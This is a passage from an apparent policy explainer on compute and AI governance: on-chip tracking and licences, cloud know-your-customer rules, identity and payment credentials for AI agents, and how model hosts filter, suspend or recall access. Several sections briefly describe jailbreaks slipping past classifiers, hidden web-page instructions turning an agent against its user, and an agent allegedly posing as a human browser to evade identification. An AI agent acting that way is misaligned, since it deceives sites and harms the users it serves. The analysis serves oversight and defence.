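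Engineers have three designs. The cheapest reads the performance counters already in chips such as the H100, but these are meant for finding bugs, and Ansari considers them the weakest option because the chip's owner can reach them through the firmware. The second puts a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-proof case, where it inspects everything that passes to and from the AI chip. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down. The third, proposed by the researcher James Petrie, scatters about 10,000 small security blocks across the chip itself, each with up to 40,000 transistors. Together they would use at most about 400 million transistors, or half a per cent of the H100's 80 billion. They would therefore take up little space, but proving that they work against a determined owner is a problem.

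An overseer with a data centre's cooperation could learn a lot without new hardware. Ansari reports that classifiers using data on power use and network traffic have identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs. However, researchers have not systematically tested them against people who disguise their work.

Some proposals would make a chip stop when it reaches its usage limit, as well as report that it has. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes such caps in a plan for a worldwide "pause button" on dangerous training runs. One co-author belongs to PauseAI, which campaigns for such a pause. The paper accepts that any fixed threshold would go out of date as developers learned to do more with less computing, so it calls for regulators to revise the threshold quickly. A limit fixed in hardware would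 gradually lose its meaning, but letting someone change it remotely would give them much more power over the chip's owner.

### Limits on connecting chips

Large training runs need thousands of chips that constantly exchange results. A manufacturer could let a chip communicate at full speed only with a fixed group of others, known as a pod. BIS once asked for comments on limiting traffic outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte a second, compared with the 900 gigabytes a second that the H100's fastest links carry.

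For a model with 100 billion parameters, each round of updates comes to 200 gigabytes, which takes 200 seconds to send over the slow link and less than a quarter of a second over the fast one. Across 100,000 training steps, the slow link would add more than seven months of waiting. DiLoCo, a method that Google DeepMind published in 2023, exchanged updates only once every 500 steps, which would cut the extra wait to about 11 hours. This estimate is simplified, since less frequent exchange can harm the model and a pod still has to be big enough to hold it. Start-ups have nevertheless trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections, according to Ansari. Such training methods are already making the idea less effective, though no one has built it yet.

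This is unfortunate, because connection limits have an advantage over renewable licences. The manufacturer can set the pod's connection limits at the factory and keep no way to change them, so no government gains a tool it could use against the owner in a later dispute. A buyer who distrusts the US government could at least know the full extent of the restrictions at the time of purchase.

### Licences that expire

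A renewable licence gives its issuer the most power of the five. The issuer signs a file that allows one named chip to work for a set period, such as 30 days. The chip checks the signature against a public key in its permanent memory and starts counting down. When the allowance runs out, the chip stops or slows. In a scheme that researchers at RAND, an American research institute, call offline licensing, the chip slows to 1 per cent of normal performance. The researchers compare the scheme to Intel On Demand, a commercial product that unlocks processor features when the customer pays.

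The issuer can cut off a smuggled chip by not renewing its license, without having to find the chip. People call this a kill switch even though nobody sends a signal, and the result for the owner is much the same.

A 30-day licence limits the use of a stolen chip to at most a month, but it also gives a hospital caught in a dispute at most a month to resolve it. A one-year licence gives both the thief and the hospital more time. Outages are also more disruptive under licensing than under location checks. If a location server breaks down, officials lose some information, but if a licensing system breaks down for longer than its licences last, lawful chips everywhere begin to stop working.

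The issuer's signing key would also be a valuable target for thieves. Someone who stole it could license every smuggled chip in the world, and replacing a public key etched into millions of chips would be difficult unless the designers had included spare keys. Requiring several governments to approve each licence would make both theft and misuse harder, although no one has yet worked out in detail how to do this.

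### How ready the mechanisms are

Two studies from January 2024 shaped this debate. *Secure, Governable Chips*, by Onni Aarne and colleagues at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), argued that much of the necessary technology was already on the market, in games consoles, phones and data centres. It estimated that the leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to complete the remaining work, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread widely. The RAND paper, by Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, focused on offline licensing and fixed pods, and asked whether chips with such features could safely be exempted from some export restrictions.

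Ansari's 2026 review repeats the CNAS schedule and agrees that the H100 contains useful parts. It is more pessimistic because Ansari graded what anyone had publicly shown to work, whereas CNAS and RAND looked at what a chip company could develop from existing features. Ansari also took the more cautious view when sources disagreed. On that basis, Ansari rates only software location checks as near-term and treats metering and off switches as research projects. Ansari based these ratings on published sources and did not build or attack anything. But two years had passed since the CNAS study, and an assessment Ansari cites still found no functional prototypes of on-chip controls.

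The CNAS schedule totals five and a half to eight years. If chipmakers had started in January 2027, the stronger mechanisms would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. The four years allowed for the mechanisms to spread seem about right if the world's computing power doubles annually. Ansari worries that chip production may not stay concentrated in a few companies for that long.

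Ansari recommends aiming for chips that reveal tampering attempts, rather than chips that nobody can break. Nuclear inspectors take this approach when they put seals on equipment they can't guard all day. The standard suits location checks and usage meters, whose purpose is to provide information. It suits licences less well, because a seal on a stolen chip in Shenzhen is useless if no inspector will ever look at it.

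### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress have taken up location verification, the mildest of these ideas. As introduced in May 2025, the Chip Security Act would have given exporters of controlled AI chips 180 days to add it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised text 42 to 0 in March 2026.

The revised bill would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on every covered chip that goes abroad. The mechanism must allow "reliable verification" of whether someone has illegally diverted the chip, according to the text quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026). It may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) lists inspections, company statements and location signals among the options.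 The committee expressly left out any requirement for a kill switch.

The bill would not necessarily put anything new in a chip, because the Commerce Department could accept paperwork and occasional visits, roughly what exporters rely on now. The requirement also covers only techniques that are feasible on the day the bill becomes law. That favours location checks in software, which can use existing hardware, and seems to rule out anything that needs a new chip design.

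Rehman, who disclaims any legal experience, makes a good point about the visits. The bill calls them "periodic", and an owner who knows the date can borrow chips to fill the empty racks. Surprise visits need not be large to work. If a buyer had secretly sold a tenth of its chips, an inspector who picked 30 serial numbers at random and asked to see them would find at least one missing with a probability of

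$$1 - 0.9^{30} \approx 96\%.$$

Whether any of this becomes law depends on the 2027 defence bill. By November, senators were considering adding three chip measures to it, including the Chip Security Act. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, first backed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026). His was the last approval the measures needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), and Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century. Scott specifically supported chip-tracking technology in a television interview on 7 December (EconoTimes, *Scott Seeks Nvidia Board Testimony as Lawmakers Examine How Chips Reached China*).

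The latest text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dates from 8 December. According to RIA Novosti's *В США ужесточат ограничения на экспорт чипов в Китай* (2026), it would limit chip shipments to China and Macau to half the volume that goes to users in the United States, and would require the Commerce Department to refuse licences for the most advanced chips. Both measures apply at the border. The Russian state agency's short account does not mention location checks, so it is too early to count them as agreed. The bill still needed votes in both chambers and the president's signature.

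### The quarrel over kill switches

China reacted to American proposals for tracking features in chips before Congress had voted on any of them. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 in China again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features and claims by American experts that Nvidia's location and remote shutdown technology was mature. Nvidia said that its chips had no backdoors, and nobody has publicly shown otherwise. Chinese officials had their own reasons to steer buyers towards Huawei, but the American proposals allowed them to justify doing so on security grounds.

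Five days later David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a post called "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." He argued that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a gift to hackers, because no one can build a weakness that only the right people will find. He accepted tools that the customer controls, such as software for finding a lost phone, but opposed controls that the owner can't remove.

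His argument is strong against renewable licences, because hospitals, banks and power companies would all come to depend on one licensing system, and a flaw in it could harm them all at once. It is weaker against location checks, in which the chip only signs a number and returns it, giving the server no way to switch the chip off. A mechanism described in a public law is also not a secret backdoor, and customers already place a lot of trust in Nvidia, since its chips run only firmware that Nvidia has signed. Still, any feature that responds to outside requests over a network can have bugs. A government that can see where every chip is may also find it easier to ask for further powers over the chips, though adding remote shutdown would take new hardware in most designs.

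Nvidia also belongs to a trade group, the Semiconductor Industry Association, which came out against the bill in March 2026 and described its tracking mandates as "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, told MIT Technology Review that November that whenever technical safeguards came up, Nvidia's representatives privately responded, "yeah, of course we can do this". "They never put anything in writing," he added, in remarks reproduced by Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). Nvidia did not respond to the magazine's request to confirm his account.

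The only public account of those conversations comes from Foster, who wants his bill to pass. But his account fits what Nvidia has built, and it may also be compatible with a generous reading of the association's letter. Fleet Intelligence shows that Nvidia can estimate the location of a willing customer's chip. It is less clear whether Nvidia could do this for every exported chip, including those whose owners want to hide them, and nobody has tested it at scale. A trial with a few thousand chips in Malaysia or Singapore, including a team paid to try to evade the location checks, would provide better evidence than more letters.

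Foreign governments may not care much about these distinctions. When senators moved in July 2026 to put the three measures into the defence bill, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). The reaction of countries such as Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates matters more, since they buy American chips lawfully and most of the checks would run there. A location check would require little of them, but they would have strong reason to refuse a licence that Washington could decline to renew.

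### The Clipper chip

The closest precedent is Reber's historical example, the Clipper chip. In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a chip, designed by the National Security Agency, to encrypt telephone calls. Each chip had its own secret key, and the government kept a copy split into two halves, one at the Commerce Department's standards institute and the other at the Treasury. At the start of each call, the chip sent an access field containing that call's key in encrypted form. Police with legal authority for a wiretap could obtain both halves, decrypt the field and listen to the call.

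The design was secret, which made outsiders suspicious, and it had a flaw. A receiving chip checked whether the access field was genuine using a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that a user could try random fields until one passed, which took about 42 minutes on average with his equipment. That was too slow for an ordinary phone call but practical for something like email. The user still got the government's strong encryption, but the police could not decrypt the messages. Few people other than the government bought the phones, and the scheme had been abandoned by 1996.

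Much of this applies to renewable licences. Clipper's two key holders both belonged to the American executive branch, so foreign buyers had no reason to be reassured by the split. Its flaw was in hardware that the government could not patch once people had it. The secret design also kept out critics who might have caught the flaw earlier. For that reason, some designers now recommend open-source security processors that anyone can inspect.

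Clipper is a poor comparison for location checks. It was designed to let the government listen to people's conversations. A location check reveals roughly where a machine is, and the server running the check never receives the data the machine is processing. It's odd that opponents of the Chip Security Act cite Clipper, since the bill would require something much closer to the phone-finding software that Reber approves of.

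Clipper was also easier to avoid than a licence on AI chips would be. The government never required anyone to buy it, and people who disliked it could run free encryption software, such as Phil Zimmermann's PGP, on the computers they already had. AI developers can't replace an H100 with downloaded software. A developer outside China who rejects Nvidia's terms can turn to a few other American designers, which the same law would bind, or to Huawei, which can't make enough chips to meet demand in China. Clipper's failure did little harm because people could ignore it, but a badly designed licence on AI chips could stay in use for years.

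## Identity checks on cloud customers and AI agents

A location check can show roughly where an AI chip is, but not who is using it. The company that rents out the chip usually knows, because it bills the customer. Identity checks require a company that already handles the traffic to establish who each customer is, keep records, and refuse or report certain customers. That company is the provider for cloud computing and often a payment network for AI agents.

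Banks have worked this way for decades. American law requires them to identify their customers and the ultimate owners of corporate customers, examine risky customers more closely, monitor accounts, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. The government doesn't have to pay banks for this work, but the banks earn money from the customers they monitor. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) recounts that American regulators did not enforce the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985 and that few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, banks filed far more reports, and customers tried harder to avoid being reported.

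### Checks on the largest cloud customers

Egan and Heim propose similar duties for cloud companies, but only for customers who use enough computing power to train a leading model. They suggest starting at about the amount used to train OpenAI's GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million.

Suppose a start-up rents chips from such a provider. The provider adds up the start-up's chip-hours and gets a warning when the total reaches 50 per cent of the threshold, and again at 80 per cent. Before crossing the threshold, the start-up must supply proof of incorporation, the names of its directors and main owners, and a short account of what it is doing. The provider checks these against public registries and sanctions lists. It reports the start-up to the government if it fits a "high-risk" profile, for instance because nobody can tell where its money comes from. If the start-up won't cooperate,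 it loses access to the chips.

Nobody knows in advance how much computing a project will use, so a provider might notice too late that a customer has crossed the threshold. Egan and Heim reply that orders this large go through a sales team anyway, and that most customers will fall far below the threshold or far above it.

They oppose a general ban on Chinese customers. Unlike a chip seller, a cloud provider can cut off a customer at any moment and knows how much computing power each one uses. A ban would also push those customers towards providers that the United States can't supervise.

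Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, widen the proposal into four roles for the provider:

- **Securer.** It protects models and data from theft. Large providers already do this well enough to stop opportunistic thieves, though probably not a government's hackers.
- **Record keeper.** It stores information about who used how much, which investigators can consult after an incident.
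- **Verifier.** It checks customers' claims. A developer might say it is training several small models when it is really training one large one that it should have reported.
- **Enforcer.** It slows, limits or ends a customer's access.

Heim and colleagues want to keep verification separate from enforcement. A provider might cut off a customer because of police intelligence rather than its own checks, and a violation that those checks do find might call for a fine instead of disconnection.

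### What a provider can learn without reading the data

Cloud companies promise not to look at customers' code and data, and some sell services that make looking technically impossible. They still collect a lot of other information.

| Information | What it shows | How a customer could mislead the provider |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment card, internet address | Who the customer claims to be | False documents, shell companies, borrowed accounts |
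| Chips rented and hours used | The most computing the customer could have done | Hardly at all with one provider |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether the work looks like training or like serving users | Disguising the work, which probably slows it down |
| Code, training data, test results | What the model is for | The provider doesn't normally see these |

The billing records are the hardest to falsify. If a customer rents $N$ chips for a time $t$, and each can perform at most $p$ operations a second, the total $C$ cannot exceed

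$$C \le N\,p\,t.$$

A customer using 10,000 Nvidia H100s for 30 days could perform at most about $2.6 \times 10^{25}$ operations. At a more realistic 40 per cent of peak speed, the total would be about $10^{25}$, just enough to reach the European Union's training threshold. The records don't show whether those operations went into one model, many models, or something other than AI.

Traffic between chips helps cloud providers tell a large training run from a chatbot service. Heim and colleagues expect a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, exchanging data in regular patterns and communicating little with the internet. A chatbot service, by contrast, exchanges messages with its users all day. Heim and colleagues interviewed six providers and found that providers often already collect such measurements to improve their service.

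Heim and colleagues doubt that automated classifiers would be as accurate in a working data centre as they were in tests, where they reached 95 per cent, because the researchers had mostly run the test jobs themselves, on few types of hardware. Even if the accuracy held, most of the jobs a classifier flagged would be false alarms, because reportable jobs are rare. If 20 of 10,000 large jobs were reportable, a classifier that was right 95 per cent of the time would find 19 of them and wrongly flag about 500 others. A provider could use those results to decide whom to question, but it would be reckless to cut customers off because of them.

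### The law so far

For years, American export law did not cover rented computing. BIS said in a 2009 opinion that providing computing power through the cloud was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The first attempt at identity checks was aimed at hackers who were renting American servers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. In January 2024, the department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify foreign customers and their owners, make foreign resellers do the same, and report any foreign customer training a powerful model that could help with cyberattacks. The reporting requirement came from an order that President Biden had signed in 2023. Trump revoked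 Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, before the department had finished the rule, but left his own 2021 order in place.

Washington then returned to the problem through export controls. Since January 2026, a company that wants to sell Nvidia's H200 to China has had to meet conditions that include know-your-customer and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026). The rule of 19 November 2026 goes further by making data centres responsible for their tenants. BIS (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the text. The Treasury, which runs American financial sanctions, has thus helped extend a similar method to computing.

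The November rule applies above a total processing score of 12 million, on the same scale that BIS uses for single chips. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is

$$\frac{12{,}000{,}000}{15{,}800} \approx 760\ \text{chips}.$$

The limit is fairly strict, since a company with 760 H100s would need over a year to reach the European training threshold. It applies to how much computing a customer can use at once, not to a running total. Morrison Foerster explains that data centres that share work over a network count as one, so an operator can't avoid the limit by spreading a Chinese customer across several buildings. A data centre can also come under the rule later if it changes whom it serves. However, the licence requirement depends on what a company knows about its customers. That standard has already worked poorly when applied to chip sellers, who gain little by asking.

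Congress has been considering a firmer legal basis in the Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026. The Act would let BIS license remote access and punish violations (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). The bill then went to the Senate Banking Committee (Latham & Watkins, 2026), and the campaign group FDD Action was still urging senators to pass it in late June (*H.R. 2683 / S. 3519, Remote Access Security Act*, 2026).

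The House and Senate versions of the bill define the cloud differently. The Senate version covers only raw computing, according to *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). A Chinese developer could avoid it by training on a managed service, where the provider also supplies the software. The House version is broader and seems to cover finished software used over the internet, which would include hosted models. IAPS recommends adding managed services to the Senate version but warns that the broadest wording could give the executive branch sweeping power over ordinary software. IAPS calculates that renting, the gap the bill addresses, would raise China's supply of advanced AI computing by about 60 per cent if reports that Chinese firms may rent the equivalent of 670,000 H100s are right.

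A milder bill, the Cloud Security Act, appeared in June. It would let cloud companies voluntarily report suspected misuse to the Commerce Department, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), from the news agency IANS. Voluntary reports would help with companies that already want to cooperate.

India has gone further than the United States in requiring companies to identify their customers. In 2022 its computer emergency agency ordered data centres, cloud companies and virtual private network (VPN) services to record customers' verified names, addresses and reasons for using the service, and to keep the records for five years. Several large VPN companies removed their servers from India and served Indian customers from abroad. China's cybersecurity law requires real-name registration for many online services. The European Union's AI Act puts its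 main duties on those who develop and use AI, and does not require cloud companies to check the identity of customers who rent chips.

### Tying an agent to a person

A cloud company at least has a contract with its customer, but a shop that receives an order from an AI agent may not know who built the agent or whom it works for. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes shared systems outside the agents that would let others attribute an agent's actions, shape its interactions and repair the damage it does. It compares these systems to HTTPS, which lets a browser confirm it has reached the right website.

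The basic element is an agent identifier. An earlier paper by Chan and colleagues, *IDs for AI Systems* (2024), attaches the identifier to a single running copy of a model, such as one chat session, because millions of people may use the same model and only one session may be causing trouble. Someone dealing with the agent could use the identifier to look up who runs it and whether it was involved in past incidents.

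An identifier is of limited use unless it leads to somebody who can answer for the agent. A bank or an AI company could check the user's identity and vouch for the agent to a shop without revealing the user's name. If the agent then committed fraud, a court could order the bank or AI company to identify the user.

The agent also needs proof of what its user has allowed. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South et al., 2025) builds on OAuth, the standard that lets people give one website limited access to their account on another. The user's service issues a permission token, a signed file that might let one agent spend up to $120 on shoes before midnight. A shop checks the signature and the terms, and can see that the token doesn't cover a laptop.

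The issuer can revoke tokens in two main ways. It can publish a list of cancelled tokens, which shops have to keep checking, or it can make tokens expire after a few minutes and stop renewing them. Expiry is simpler, but as with expiring chip licences, a failure in the issuer's system soon stops every honest agent too. If shops instead ask the issuer about every token, the issuer learns where each agent goes.

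These checks show who sent the agent and what it may do, but not whether it is behaving well. A malicious web page can contain hidden instructions that make an agent act against its user. The agent's credentials would still be valid, though the spending limit would at least cap the loss.

Agents can also avoid identification by posing as a person with a browser. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, alleging that its shopping agent did this on Amazon's site. Perplexity replied that an agent acting for a customer should have the customer's rights, and accused Amazon of bullying. Amazon has shopping agents of its own, so it may also have a competitive reason to want rivals' agents to identify themselves.

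### A purchase, step by step

Say Maria asks an agent to buy running shoes for less than $120 with her bank card. Under the systems card networks now offer, the agent gets a substitute card number instead of her real one. The substitute works only for that agent and within limits she has approved. The purchase can fail at six points.

| Step | Who can refuse | What they can check | What the refusal stops |
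|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Maria gives the instruction | The agent's provider | Her account and her request | This task, or her whole account |
| 2. The agent visits the shop | The shop, or a company that screens its visitors | The agent's signature | This agent on one site, or on many |
| 3. The agent asks for a card credential | The card network or Maria's bank | Whether the agent is enrolled and Maria has approved | All this agent's purchases with her card |
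| 4. The agent checks out | The shop's payment processor | Signs of fraud, and the kind of business | This sale |
| 5. The processor sends the payment on | The card network | Whether the credential fits the agent and its limits | This payment, or every payment by the agent |
| 6. The bank authorises it | Maria's bank | Her balance and usual spending | This payment, or her card |

If the shoes never arrive, Maria can still dispute the charge, and a signed record of her instruction would help settle who made the mistake.

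No single company sees the whole purchase. The agent's provider knows what Maria asked for but not whether she can pay. Her bank sees the amount and the shop, but usually not the goods. If the order were for laboratory equipment that could help make a weapon, the seller would probably be best placed to notice.

A card network's refusal also has much wider effects than a shop's. If the shop turns the agent away, Maria can try another, but if a card network stops recognising the agent's developer, none of that developer's customers can use the agent to pay with that network's cards at any shop.

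### Who keeps the registers

In October 2025, Visa published its Trusted Agent Protocol, which it developed with Cloudflare. An approved agent signs each message it sends to a shop, and the message includes a time stamp and a label showing whether the agent is browsing or buying. The shop looks up the agent's public key in a directory that Visa runs and checks the signature. The time stamp lets the shop reject a message that an impostor has recorded and sent again later. Mastercard's Agent Pay requires agents to register with Mastercard before they can use its substitute card numbers. In both cases, a private company decides which agents count as trusted.

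The underlying signature method, Web Bot Auth, is more open. Anyone with a domain name can take part, because an agent's operator publishes a key on its own website and any other site can fetch it to check the agent's signature. Engineers at the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical rules, are turning the method into a common standard. But a valid signature only proves which domain the agent belongs to, and many sites will let Cloudflare, which handles traffic for about a fifth of all websites, decide which agents to admit.

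Google took a different approach in its Agent Payments Protocol of September 2025. The user signs a "mandate" that states what the agent may buy, and later either signs the final basket or lets the agent proceed within the agreed limits. Participants at first keep their own lists of trusted partners instead of sharing a single register. In January 2026 Google added the Universal Commerce Protocol, developed with Shopify and several large retailers, which covers the rest of a sale, from finding a product to after-sales support. Mastercard followed in March with Verifiable Intent, an open specification developed with Google for a tamper-resistant record of what a customer authorised.

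Public bodies have moved later than the card networks, which already had working products and partners when the US standards institute, NIST, started an AI agent standards initiative in February 2026. NIST asked for comments on how companies could adapt existing identity standards to agents. Shops will join the register that admits the most agents, and developers will join the one that most shops accept, so a few registers could become hard to avoid fairly quickly, much as SWIFT did.

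AI agents can already pay without a card network or bank. In May 2025 the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase introduced x402, which lets software pay for web services directly in digital dollars. But the company that issues those dollars can often still block payments by freezing the funds held at a given address.

### What identity checks cost and catch in banking

Banking has by far the longest record of identity checks, and it is not very encouraging. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial institutions spent $274.1 billion worldwide on financial crime compliance in 2022, including $40.7 billion in the United States. The estimate comes from LexisNexis Risk Solutions, which sells compliance services and benefits when the problem looks big. Small firms spend more relative to their size. The US Government Accountability Office studied 11 banks in 2020 and found that compliance made up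 about 2 per cent of operating expenses at the three smallest and less than 1 per cent at the three largest.

The Bank Policy Institute, a lobby group for large American banks, surveyed 19 of them about 2017. They had reviewed roughly 16 million alerts and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports. At the median bank, 4 per cent of the reports led to a follow-up inquiry from law enforcement. If that rate held across the group, investigators followed up about one alert in 600:

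$$\frac{640{,}000 \times 0.04}{16{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.16\%.$$

The banks wanted lighter rules, and police can use a report without telling the bank. Tax investigators say the main suspect appeared in some bank filing in nearly nine in ten of the cases they recommended for prosecution between 2022 and 2024. But banks also report every large cash transaction, so a suspect's appearance in a filing doesn't mean the filing helped catch them. Europol estimated in 2016 that European authorities confiscated only about 1 per cent of criminal profits. Deterrence may be the checks' main benefit, but nobody knows how much crime they deter.

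The best evidence on whether firms that set up companies carry out identity checks is an experiment described in *Global Shell Games* (2014). The political scientists Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as consultants who wanted untraceable companies, and sent about 7,400 emails to such firms in more than 180 countries. In nearly half of the replies, the firm did not ask for proper identification, and in 22 per cent it asked for none. Firms in well-known tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. A cloud company that accepts a shell company's papers may therefore not learn who controls it.

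Banks also drop lawful customers, because a small account isn't worth the risk of a large fine. Merchants Bank of California handled most of the money that people in the United States sent to Somalia through transfer companies until February 2015, when it closed those companies' accounts under regulatory pressure. Many Somali families depended on the money for food. A 2017 study for the Charity & Security Network found that two thirds of American charities working abroad had trouble with banks, mostly delayed transfers and extra demands for documents.

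Cloud checks of the kind Egan and Heim propose should make fewer errors than identity checks in consumer banking. A provider would examine perhaps a few dozen companies, each spending tens of millions of dollars, so it could afford to visit their offices and trace their owners, and it would have reason to keep them as customers. Agent checks more closely resemble consumer banking, with huge numbers of users who each bring in very little revenue. An automated system will make most of the decisions, and someone whose agent it rejects by mistake may never have a human review the case. Designers of agent registers should probably expect banking's error rates and plan for appeals from the start.

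### Ways around the checks

Checks on cloud customers would miss some of the most important developers, such as Google and Meta, which train models on their own chips in their own data centres. Heim and colleagues want the checks to cover companies' internal use too, but the provider would then be checking itself, so a regulator would need inspectors. Al Ramiah and colleagues include identity checks on private chip buyers in their plan for a global pause on dangerous training.

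A customer can also divide work between providers so that none of them sees the full total. A developer could train a model for a month with one company, move the model file to a second and finish at a third. Banks call a similar tactic "structuring", in which customers keep each deposit below the $10,000 that triggers a report. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers also look at how fast a customer is computing, because training a large model requires many chips at once, whichever provider supplies them. Egan and Heim want providers to compare customer lists. Doing so may raise competition-law problems, though a technique called private set intersection would let two companies find the customers they share without revealing the rest.

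Much of the danger lies below any sensible computing threshold. A criminal running an open-weight model for hacking may need only one server with eight chips, about a hundredth of what the November rule allows a Chinese company. Thresholds are weaker still when a model can work longer on each answer. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that by using more computing when the model runs, a developer could get abilities with $10^{24}$ training operations that would otherwise take $10^{26}$. Checking users at that stage is harder because requests are small, numerous and often written by other software. The paper examines 20 mechanisms for overseeing models in use and finds that 15 rely on technology already in commercial service, but that none of the 20 is adequate against a state that runs the model itself.

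Hundreds of companies rent out AI chips, and online marketplaces let individuals rent out a spare machine. If the rules exempt small providers, people with something to hide will go to them. Covering every provider will make the market more concentrated, because the fixed cost of a compliance department favours Amazon and Microsoft. Exempting small customers instead of small providers would avoid some of these problems, since a firm with only a few hundred chips would never have a customer large enough to need checking.

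Every check also creates a store of personal documents that someone can steal. In October 2025 the chat service Discord disclosed that hackers had reached a contractor's system and might have obtained about 70,000 users' identity photographs, many of them submitted to prove the users' age. Cloud companies could keep this risk small by asking only their biggest customers for documents. This is harder with agents, because a register that links each agent to a person could become a detailed record of what people buy, read and ask for. A company that confirms a user is verified, without passing on the name, would leave much less for thieves and officials to find. Investigators would then need a court order to get the name from that company. That would slow them down when an agent was emptying someone's account, though the bank could still stop the payments.

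## Blocking and releasing access to hosted AI models

The company that hosts an AI model controls it more directly than a cloud company or a bank does, because every request must pass through the host's computers. In June 2026, Anthropic withdrew two models from everyone within hours of receiving a letter from the US government, although the government had told it to exclude only foreigners.

### From a request to an answer

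When a programmer asks Anthropic's model Claude to look for flaws in some software, Anthropic first checks which account sent the request and whether it has used up its allowance. Then a classifier, a smaller AI system, checks whether the request is dangerous. If the classifier flags the request, Anthropic can refuse it or pass it to a weaker model. Otherwise the main model writes an answer, which a classifier can also check. Anthropic may also store the exchange and search later for patterns that no single request would show, such as fifty accounts all probing the same power company.

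Filters work much better when the provider can also suspend accounts. Suppose a filter stops 99 per cent of jailbreaks (attempts to trick a model into ignoring its safeguards) and each attempt is independent. Someone who can try 100 times will succeed at least once with a probability of

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%.$$

If the provider closes an account after five attempts, each account gives the attacker only about a 5 per cent chance of success, so the attacker has to keep opening new ones.

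Anthropic set the filters for Fable 5, one of the two models it withdrew in June, to block many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that a jailbreak that got slightly past the filters would then mostly reach harmless material. Anthropic also started keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks. Because of these measures, programmers got refusals for ordinary work, and businesses had to leave confidential material on Anthropic's computers for a month.

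Khawam (2026) notes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses these controls once it publishes a model's weights (its parameters).

### Holding a model back or recalling it

Restricting or delaying access to a model before release mostly hurts the developer, because no one relies on the model yet. Recalling a model harms people who already use it, and the harm grows with their dependence. But whoever controls release has to decide with less information than someone considering a recall, because a few weeks of testing can't reveal everything that millions of users will find.

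According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release, for thousands of hours in total. None found a "universal" jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities. Three days after the launch, the US government ordered access suspended over a reported jailbreak that Anthropic considered narrow. Careful testing before release therefore doesn't remove the need for a way to act afterwards.

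Gates and recalls can apply to some users or to all. Anthropic released its Mythos models only to selected security partners, and it can suspend one customer's account without affecting anyone else.

### Bans by country and owner

AI companies were already voluntarily excluding whole countries. OpenAI started blocking requests from China in July 2024. In September 2025 Anthropic extended its ban to companies, wherever they operate, that are more than half owned by firms based in countries where it doesn't sell, such as China and Russia. It argued that Beijing could force a Chinese firm's foreign subsidiary to share data or help its military. An executive told the Financial Times that the change would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. BIS used a similar ownership test in its November 2026 rule on rented chips.

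Providers enforce these bans by checking internet addresses, phone numbers, payment cards and company records. A customer can get around them with a virtual private network, a reseller or a false name. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, few enough for many to pass for ordinary customers. Ownership bans probably work best against established companies that want a contract and technical support.

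### The order of 12 June

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company gave it only to partners who would use it for defence. On 9 June it released a successor, Mythos 5, to those partners, and released the same underlying model with stronger safeguards to the public as Fable 5.

Within days, Amazon's security researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is an investor in Anthropic and one of its main suppliers of computing power. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the findings to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026).

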